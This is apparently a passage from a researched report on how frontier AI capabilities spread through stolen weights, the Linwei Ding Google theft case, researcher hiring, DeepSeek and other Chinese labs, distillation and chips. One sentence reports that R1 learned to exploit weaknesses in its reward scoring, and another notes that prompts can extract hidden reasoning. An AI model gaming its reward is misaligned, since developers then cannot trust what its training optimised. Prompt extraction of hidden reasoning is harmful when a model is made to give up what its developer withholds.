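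Running agents also reduces a state's totals. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. One per cent of that capacity would support between 200,000 and 8 million agents generating 25 tokens a second each, and the number would be towards the lower end for long coding sessions.

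Someone who has a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but not the cost of running it. After a theft, whether the holder can run ten copies or a million therefore still depends on compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes the point about training costs for released models.

### Keeping it running

Unlike a benchmark, which lasts minutes, a service has to run for months. The SGLang team noted that its balancing program works well only with data on which experts current requests use, so an operator has to keep measuring this and moving experts around. Ant Group built its own monitoring tools to find faults in the system. Demand also varies. On the day described above, DeepSeek used 278 servers at its peak and about 227 on average.

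This matters less for a small group, which can reload the model if its only server fails, as the K3 user did in 13 minutes. The software for K3 was also unfinished on release, and the vLLM team advised operators to check the model's tool requests and try again when one failed. Somebody would need to write those checks for an agent running unattended.

### Adapting the weights

Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on fine-tuning LLaMA, but they used its smallest version. A model with trillions of weights needs many chips just to load, and the tools for training it may not be ready. When Moonshot published K3, vLLM could already generate the practice answers needed for reward-based training, but vLLM's developers listed the full training process as future work.

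It also matters which version of a model the holder has. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in two versions, a base model for research and further training and a finished one for chat and agents. A thief might get only the finished version, which is easier to use but isn't the one Moonshot recommended for fine-tuning.

Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, sped up K3 by training a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead. K3 checks all the predicted tokens in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. On sixteen Nvidia GB300 chips, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step when writing code and about 2.6 in creative writing.

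Inferact released the helper model on the same day as K3's weights. But it had Moonshot's cooperation, and it presumably used K3 before the public could, because the helper works from K3's internal calculations. Its staff were also among the people who knew vLLM best. An ordinary small firm would probably have needed longer, so this case is better evidence of what adaptation can achieve than of how quickly others could do it.

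In general, a developer's safeguards do not reliably survive once somebody else holds the weights.

### How stolen weights differ from released ones

Many people help those who run open models. While the vLLM team was preparing for K3, an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, sped up one of its main routines, and the team tested and adopted the changes within a day. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, reported a hundredfold improvement in 26 days after DeepSeek released V4. Part of that improvement reflects how badly the software ran on the first day, but a thief working alone might be stuck with that software for much longer. Someone hiding a stolen model could not have posted the H200 report on Hugging Face or asked its readers for advice.

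A lot of this help reaches thieves anyway, because the software is public. The vLLM team's new memory management works for any model with a design like K3's, and a stolen model that resembled DeepSeek's could use everything the SGLang team wrote. A thief can also make up for some missing documentation by sending the same prompts to the stolen model and the laboratory's paid service and comparing the answers. Laboratories keep the designs of their leading models secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the public software would work with them. The more unpublished inventions a model contains, the more a thief without the code would have to write from scratch.

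A laboratory may also have built its model for chips that the thief does not have. Google, for example, designs its own. The thief can convert the weights to another format, but the laboratory's serving code would need rewriting. K3 suggests how much a mismatch can slow a model. Its weights are in a half-byte format that Nvidia's newest chips process directly and the H200 does not. K3 generated 17 tokens a second on the user's sixteen H200s, compared with 111 on eight GB300s. The two setups used different software, but the user blamed the conversion for most of the slowness. The H20 engineers recovered a large part of a similar loss, but the work took specialists and access to real traffic.

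LLaMA falls between theft and release, since Meta did not choose to publish it but everyone could download it. Within weeks volunteers were improving the software for it as if Meta had released it openly. A thief who published stolen weights would probably get the same help, but would alert the laboratory and share the model with rivals. A state that wanted to keep its theft secret would have to rely on its own engineers. If they had experience comparable to the SGLang team's, that team's two months may be a fair guide to how long they would need for a model with a familiar design.

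Stolen weights also do not improve. By August 2026 anyone could download a newer version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but a thief would have to steal each new version of a closed model. Improvements in public software would still lower the thief's running costs, but the model would fall further behind the laboratory's latest.

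## Stolen files and hired people: the Google theft case and the market for researchers

Someone with a model's weights can run it, but building the next model takes knowledge that the first model's builders have. An actor without that knowledge can look for it in the builders' documents or hire the builders. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, could have supplied the documents and been the hire. He copied more than a thousand internal files while presenting himself to Chinese investors as one of the few people who could build what the files described.

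### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that made graphics processors (GPUs) run AI jobs efficiently. In May 2022 he began pasting text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop. He saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, and continued for about a year. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number of files at more than 500. By February 2025 prosecutors had raised it to more than 1,000, according to the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. At the trial they counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed trade secrets in 105 of the documents.

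Those 105 documents described the hardware and software that train and run AI models. Some gave the chip architecture and software design of Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, a chip the company designs for its own AI work. Others covered Google's GPU systems and its cluster management system, the software that assigns work to thousands of chips so that they act as one computer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* also lists the software through which the chips communicate and a network card Google designed. The charges did not concern model weights, training data or the recipe for any particular model.

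### Two start-ups and a sales pitch

In June 2022 the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. Ding accepted and did not tell Google. He spent almost five months in China from the end of October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. The Wire China, which covered the trial, describes a plan to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. Rongshu sought $5 million to $8 million, but none of the three leading venture capital firms that met Ding and the chairman invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, replied that it needed more detail on how the system would work to judge whether the plan was feasible.

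Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and by the end of May was running his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop cluster management software. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups, and in November signed an agreement giving one of its affiliates 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. MiraclePlus now denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

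Rongshu's slides credited Ding with leading the design of a Google accelerator system, though Google employed him as a mid-level engineer. In his own slides for MiraclePlus's investor day in Beijing in November 2023, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. A few days later he sent Zhisuan's staff a document saying that they had experience with Google's platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" before adapting it to Chinese conditions. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard.

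Google found out from an outside tip in late December 2023. FBI agents searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### Verdict and sentence

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which in this case required an intent to benefit the Chinese government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand but in August acquitted Ding of espionage, because the evidence did not show that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files. It suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling.

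The same ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Chhabria calling it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" at the sentencing on 1 September. He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient.

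Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

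### What the files were worth without the team

There is no public evidence that Zhisuan or anyone else built a working system from the files. Prosecutors did not show that Ding sent the files to anybody or opened them after uploading them, although he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023. They alleged that the demonstration video he sent to MiraclePlus showed him explaining technology that Google had built. The case is therefore about how useful the files might have been to a reader, and the expert witnesses disagreed on that.

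The government's experts testified that the documents would let someone "skip huge parts of the design process" of an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. But he accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors, Miller (2026) reported in *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*. Each witness was speaking for one side, but most of what they said is compatible, because documents can save a capable team years of trial and error even if a team without that ability could not build anything from them. The description of the American bomb that Klaus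 Fuchs passed to Soviet physicists gave them similar help.

Ding's files were less useful because they were PDFs of pictures and text. The charges refer to design specifications, so a reader would have had to write and test much of the software again. The engineers who came close to DeepSeek's serving speed in 2025 had a better start because DeepSeek had released working code. Ding's method of copying also removed the authors' names and the record of which folders the documents came from. A Google security specialist told the court that this helped the files get past the company's monitoring software. Without that information or Ding's help, a reader would also have been unsure how the documents related to each other or which of two versions was current.

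Much of the material also described parts of a system that Google had built for itself. According to a recruiter, one Chinese company that considered hiring Ding thought Google's infrastructure was mostly "self developed", highly integrated and mature, so its employees might not adapt well elsewhere. If engineers who can learn a new system would have this problem, a specification that depends on Google's other software would be even harder to use elsewhere. Anyone who wanted chips based on the TPU documents would also have had to complete the design and find a factory able to make them.

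The defence argued that many of the documents were hardly secret, since more than 160,000 Google employees could open them and patents had already disclosed some of the contents. The jury was unconvinced, but the breadth of access illustrates how far more of a company's employees can have access to its specifications than know how to build from them.

Zhisuan lacked staff and money as well as skill. Besides Ding, it had two full-time employees and one part-time one. The most that Rongshu had asked investors for, $8 million, would rent 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 16 days at the 2026 price of $2.05 per chip per hour. In November 2023 a state-owned Shanghai group offered Ding compute and a joint investment of 10 million yuan, but only if the head of MiraclePlus took part in the company. The FBI came to Ding's home two months later. A well-funded company with the same files and more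 time might have got much further, so Ding's failure is weak evidence of how long missing know-how would delay a serious competitor.

### What an employer can't keep

Ding understood that he could offer more than the documents. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Moma, Google's internal website, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were subject to the rules, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job.

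This overstated what the law allows, because a former employee who reveals a trade secret from memory can still be liable. But it is close to how the labour market works in California, where many of the leading laboratories are based. The state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that bars someone from a lawful occupation, and a law in force since 2024 extends this to non-compete clauses signed in other states. A researcher can resign from one laboratory and start at its closest competitor within days. The former employer can sue over copied files, as Google could have done here, but it would struggle to prove that the researcher had passed on an idea that takes only a few sentences to explain. It has no claim to the researcher's general skill.

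Britain gives employers more freedom to restrict departing staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to paid non-compete periods of up to a year. Because the field moves fast, a year's delay removes much of the value of what a researcher knows about unpublished work, but much less of the value of the researcher's judgement.

### Meta buys a team

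Meta's recruitment in 2025 tested what hired researchers can do for a company that already has chips. The company was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and had a large AI staff, but Llama 4, the model family it released in April, disappointed many developers. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg's memo announcing the group named eleven recruits, most of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also hired three researchers who had earlier moved together from DeepMind to OpenAI's Zurich office, so it gained a team with an established way of working.

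The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta claimed it could now match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the compute. Independent testers at Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark far above Llama 4 and a little behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Epoch AI has estimated that, up to 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a saving of slightly less than threefold a year. Meta claimed a saving of more than tenfold. If that claim is right, Meta gained more than it would have by waiting. This is the best evidence in this section that hiring experienced people can quickly close a gap, since the obvious alternative explanation, more chips, would not explain why Meta needed less compute.

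This evidence is still far from conclusive. The claim is Meta's own, and it compares against a model that was probably inefficient for its date, which makes a large improvement easier. During the same year, Meta could read everything that DeepSeek and others published about cheaper training. It also reorganised its AI work, replaced managers and rebuilt its training software, and any of these might have helped without the recruits. Wired reported in August 2025 that at least three of the recruits had already resigned, and that two of them had returned to OpenAI after less than a month.

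Even on the most favourable reading, the recruits needed about nine months and Meta's existing resources to produce a competitive model. Ding had neither the time nor the resources, and probably had less skill than he claimed. The two cases suggest that experienced people are most useful to an organisation that already has the other resources it needs.

### Between the United States and China

Some senior researchers have openly made the move that Ding was planning. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in early 2025, after some seventeen years at Google, to lead fundamental research at ByteDance's AI group, Seed. Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on AI agents, joined Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Both companies already had large engineering teams and a great deal of compute, so outsiders cannot work out what either man contributed from improvements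 in the companies' models. Nor can they easily tell whether he brought particular methods or mainly a sense of which projects to drop.

Moves like these attract attention partly because they are uncommon. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Share of top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
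|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

A follow-up by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research organisation, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's share seems to have grown mainly because more of the people it trains stay there from the beginning, rather than because researchers left America in large numbers. Most of DeepSeek's researchers, for example, have never worked abroad. American laboratories still depend heavily on Chinese-born researchers, who made up seven of the eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's memo, according to the New York Times.

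However, conference papers are a poor guide to who has frontier know-how. The researchers with the most valuable unpublished knowledge often work at companies that no longer let them publish it, so the count may leave them out.

China has also begun to restrict travel by people in its AI industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might disclose confidential information and that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China stopped two founders of Manus, an AI agent company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country while officials reviewed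 the sale.

These are all press reports, and the Chinese government has not published a general rule. They show that officials want to keep certain people, but the limits also reflect a fear of detention, so they are not purely evidence about know-how. The limits also hurt China, since a researcher who cannot travel misses the conversations in which foreign colleagues explain what their papers leave out. In Collins's study of the TEA laser, nobody managed to build one without such contact.

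### Does know-how spread mainly through people?

Pilz, Heim and Brown, who studied how cheaper training spreads AI capabilities, remarked that efficiency gains now spread mainly through staff who switch companies. Leading laboratories have largely stopped publishing their methods, so a competitor has to discover a method itself, steal it, or hire someone who knows it, which is legal and common. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

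If people were the main carriers of know-how, Anthropic should have gained a great deal from these moves, and its models have done very well. But engineers also prefer to join a company that is already succeeding, so the figures would look the same if Anthropic's success had attracted the staff and the moves had contributed little to it.

Other methods have spread without any known hire, as when the SGLang team nearly matched DeepSeek's serving speed using published papers and code. But DeepSeek wanted others to understand its work, so the case does not show how quickly outsiders would have rediscovered a method it had kept secret. Laboratories may also arrive at the same unpublished method independently, because they face the same problems and read the same older papers. An outsider who sees two companies using similar methods cannot tell independent discovery from a leak.

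It is therefore plausible that unpublished training methods spread mainly through people who change employers, but doubtful that publicly described methods do. Settling the question would require a list of specific methods, the date each laboratory first used them, and the dates when people who knew them changed employers. If movement matters most, a competitor should usually adopt a method within a few months of such a hire, and laboratories that made no such hire should lag well behind. If adoption dates cluster regardless of who moved, publication and independent discovery matter more.

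The comparison would have to account for compute, since a company with more chips can test more ideas and pay more for staff. A useful measure, based on Meta's claim, would be the compute a laboratory needs to reach a fixed level of performance before and after a group of recruits arrives. Differences in employment law could also help. If DeepMind's methods reach competitors later when the people who know them work in London under a year's non-compete than when they work in California, the methods probably spread through those people.

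Career websites give rough dates for researchers' moves between laboratories. Internal records show when each method was adopted, but the laboratories have little reason to publish those dates, because a list of methods and when each came into use is the kind of document Ding was convicted of taking.

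## DeepSeek and the Chinese laboratories: home-grown skill, copied outputs or chips

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, has published much of the know-how that a competitor would otherwise have to steal or hire people to get. In December 2024 it released V3, which in DeepSeek's own tests performed about as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. R1 followed in January 2025 and came close to OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek is the strongest known case of a team outside the leading laboratories nearly catching up with them, and other Chinese companies have since come similarly close. People usually explain the small lag in one of three ways: Chinese teams developed the skill themselves, they trained their models on the outputs of American ones, or they had enough American chips despite the export controls.

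### What DeepSeek published about V3

Most of the methods in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) are for training a large model on fewer or slower chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made for the Chinese market. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that works well only if the experts share the tokens fairly evenly. Developers usually encourage this by penalizing imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's chance of selection after every training step, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones.

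The team also did much of the calculation with one-byte numbers instead of the usual two-byte ones, which saved memory and time. It wrote routines that let the chips keep calculating while data travelled between them, partly making up for the H800's slow connections. It trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, which improved the finished model.

DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took less than two months and accounted for about 96 per cent of the hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates the total at about 2.5 million hours, using general formulas for the compute that a model of a given size needs. The reported run was therefore plausible, and efficient but not extraordinarily so.

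The $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run of V3. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. The trial runs are the most important omission for the question of know-how. Hugging Face's engineers learned from such runs which ideas worked for SmolLM3, and the figure leaves out what DeepSeek spent on the same kind of learning. A company that started with V3's report and $5.6 million could skip many of those trials, but it would have to repeat some of them if its chips or data were different.

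### Four months from o1-preview to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users and published little about the method. DeepSeek previewed a model of the same kind that November. It published R1, with its weights, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview.

The central method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a program checks them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against tests. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and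 the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those with high scores. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

DeepSeek first applied this to V3's base model without showing it any examples of written reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition to solving 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer, and it began to go back over its own steps. DeepSeek thinks solutions written by people would have been a poor guide, because people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts. Collins's laser builders had a similar problem with journal articles, which left out know-how they needed.

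R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, and a further round of training on selected answers. For general conversation, where no program can check an answer, the team used a second model to score the answers. It used this scoring only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring when trained on it for longer.

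DeepSeek took longer to acquire the missing skill than the four months between o1-preview and R1 suggest. It had published its scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, and V3's base model built on a year of earlier models. OpenAI had also been working on o1 for some time before anyone outside could use it. o1-preview showed DeepSeek that the approach worked, an advantage that the Livermore physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also had.

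### Skill learned at home

In April 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution published a study of the people named on five DeepSeek papers. Of the roughly 200 whose careers they could trace, more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only a year. If unwritten know-how about large models existed only in American laboratories, most of these researchers had no chance to learn it there.

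A list of authors does not show who made the important decisions, and even a year in a good laboratory can teach a researcher a lot. The team also stayed together, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers necessary for building skill. The R1 paper marks only five of nearly 200 authors as having left.

Later reports from Chinese laboratories are better evidence of home-grown skill, because they describe faults that the teams could not have learned to fix from any American model's answers.

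| Model | Published | Weights | Training text | Trouble its developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | No rollbacks in pre-training |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion tokens | No jumps in the error rate, after a change to the training method |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion tokens | Reinforcement learning failed with some fast routines |
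| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion tokens | Repeated jumps in the error rate |

V3 had trained smoothly, but its successor did not. The error rate kept jumping, even after the team returned to a saved version of the model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the team traces the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the process of choosing experts seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the weights. This added about 20 per cent to the training time, so the software did it only for a while after each jump. The other was to cap the extreme values. DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why either remedy works, and it published them partly so that others could find out.

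Another of V4's problems is easy to miss. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, including a job in which the model is writing practice answers for reinforcement learning. Restarting the unfinished answers, the obvious solution, would gradually teach the model to write short ones, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek avoided this by saving every token as the model wrote it and resuming from there. A team that had not thought of this might have noticed its model's answers getting shorter without knowing why.

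Zhipu AI, also called Z.AI, and Tsinghua University ran into different problems. According to *GLM-5* (2026), they adopted an attention method from DeepSeek that saves compute by having the model look back at only the most relevant tokens. The fast routines for picking those tokens gave slightly different results each time, and with some of them the model's performance collapsed after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Switching to a slower routine that always gave the same result solved the problem. They also found that an older DeepSeek design performed worse than expected when combined with their own training method, and that DeepSeek had chosen one of the design's settings to suit the H800 chip, so other chips needed a different value.

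Borrowing still saved the GLM-5 team a lot of training. The team adapted its model to the new attention method with 20 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion. Ideas have also passed from other Chinese laboratories to DeepSeek. Moonshot modified Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights), to make Kimi K2's training stable. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model completed pre-training without a jump in the error rate, and DeepSeek used a version of Muon for V4. Chinese laboratories therefore don't each have to rediscover everything, and part of what looks like home-grown skill comes from methods their domestic competitors have published.

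Kimi K3 took this further in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model of its size. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company claimed that new designs and better training recipes gave about 2.5 times as much improvement for the same compute as in its previous model, but it did not disclose the training data or methods at launch. It published a technical report later. Research notes on that report posted on Hugging Face, also called *Kimi K3*, describe a final stage in which Moonshot trained nine specialist models and merged them into one, as DeepSeek had done with more than ten for V4.

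Moonshot's K3 came very near the frontier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. Unlike DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot did not price K3 below American models. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier.

The companies wrote all these reports themselves and chose which faults to describe, usually ones they had fixed. The reports show that the teams have the skill to train very large models, but do not rule out that they also had help.

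### Learning from American answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. The weaker model picks up the stronger one's ways of solving problems. A developer can do this openly with its own models. When DeepSeek merged its specialist models into V4, V4 wrote its own answers, and at every token the training compared V4's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those the specialists gave. An outsider using a commercial service gets the text of an answer and at most a few of those probabilities, and so learns less from each answer.

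A June 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, lists four ways unauthorised distillation can still be useful. The developer can have the stronger model write training examples. It can extract that model's step-by-step reasoning, which many American companies hide but carefully worded prompts sometimes reveal. It can use the model to remove errors and duplicates from training data. And it can have the stronger model grade the answers of the developer's own model during reinforcement learning, which matters most for tasks too complicated for a simple program to check, such as translating a large body of code into another programming language.

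GLM-5's developers wanted problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. A model learns little from problems that are far too easy or far too hard for it, so checking which ones an American model could solve was an easy way to find problems worth practising on. The GLM-5 team could have done this without training on any text the American models wrote.

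#### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, days after R1's release. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

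The US government adopted the accusation in April 2026, in a White House memorandum, quoted by CNAS, that described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models and said most of those responsible were in China. In September the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the advisory alleges that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies claim that DeepSeek used the data for both V3 and R1, and that the $5.6 million figure leaves out the true cost of this data. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer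 stations", which hide a customer's location, and spread their requests over pools of premium accounts.

The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both models came out after GLM-5, so any tokens it took from them could only have helped its later models.

#### DeepSeek's reply and the sceptics

DeepSeek answered part of the charge before the advisory appeared. It says in an appendix to the R1 paper that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek denies adding such material on purpose. During Nature's review of the paper in 2025, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. These statements cover only V3's pre-training and R1's use of OpenAI's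 reasoning. The advisory's claims are wider, so the copying the agencies describe could have happened even if DeepSeek's statements are true.

Tunstall, of the SmolLM3 team, who was one of Nature's reviewers, told the journal that he could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it had not needed to. Within days of R1's release, for instance, a doctoral student at Berkeley got similar behaviour from a tiny model on a number puzzle for less than $30. This was a very small test, though, and the student started from a Chinese model that might have learned from American models' answers on the web.

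Volume is another reason for doubt. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1 per cent. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that all 16 million came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, which would put DeepSeek's share at between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion. Lambert thought this too little to make much difference to a large model. CNAS instead divides the total evenly among the three companies, which gives each far more than the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that, by Epoch AI's estimate, went into R1. Anthropic can see only what passes through its own accounts, however, and DeepSeek may have collected far more elsewhere.

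CNAS argues that technically able companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run campaigns to copy other models' outputs unless they benefited. That is probably right, but the benefit could be small. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for a strong model's output, even 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, which is little for a company training frontier models, so a modest benefit would justify it. CNAS concedes that nobody can isolate the gain, since that would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data. It also notes that Chinese models do best on science and programming tests, which could be because they copied those skills or because their developers concentrated on them.

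#### What copied answers can't supply

Post-training depends heavily on judgement about what a good answer looks like and which tasks to practise on. The outputs of an American company's model reflect that judgement, so a laboratory that trains on them can skip much of the work of writing examples and finding expert graders, and some of the trial and error over how a model should reason or use tools. In post-training, copied outputs can therefore replace know-how that the laboratory's staff lack.

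A model's answers contain almost nothing about how its developer trained it. DeepSeek could not have learned from any number of conversations with Claude that its own expert layers were producing extreme values, nor could the GLM-5 team have learned which routine was ruining its training run. Those faults came from the teams' own designs, software and chips, and someone had to examine the run to find the cause. Most of V3's chip hours went on training runs of this kind, while post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million, or about 0.2 per cent.

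Distillation also works best on a model that is already good. A strong base model can learn from harder examples and solves more reinforcement learning problems. DeepSeek had to build V3's base before it could make R1. How much a company gains from copying outputs therefore depends on its skill at building base models, which the outputs can't supply.

This division may be weakening as the copying grows. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and reports on AI, says Anthropic found that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If those messages were as long as Lambert assumed for the earlier ones, they came to between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 4 to 11 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V4. That would be enough for copied data to improve pre-training too, though engineers would still have to keep the training run stable.

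American companies may soon provide a better test of how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. The advisory recommends that they vary their answers, limit the reasoning they show, and secretly send suspected copiers to weaker models. If they do this effectively and Chinese models fall further behind within a release or two, distillation must have mattered a great deal. If the lag stays the same, distillation probably contributed less than the agencies believe, or the copiers found a way around the defences.

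### American chips

V3's 2,048 chips were probably a small part of what DeepSeek could use. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips of several kinds. Outsiders cannot check this, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. But even if the final run needed only 2,048 chips, DeepSeek would have wanted many more for trial runs, developing R1 and serving customers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China and had never been money.

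Chinese companies as a group have access to a lot of American hardware. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Companies buy some of these chips legally. The United States approved sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, and when the Chinese government told companies to hold off on buying it, they bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards, which fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in other chips, and in one case they replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

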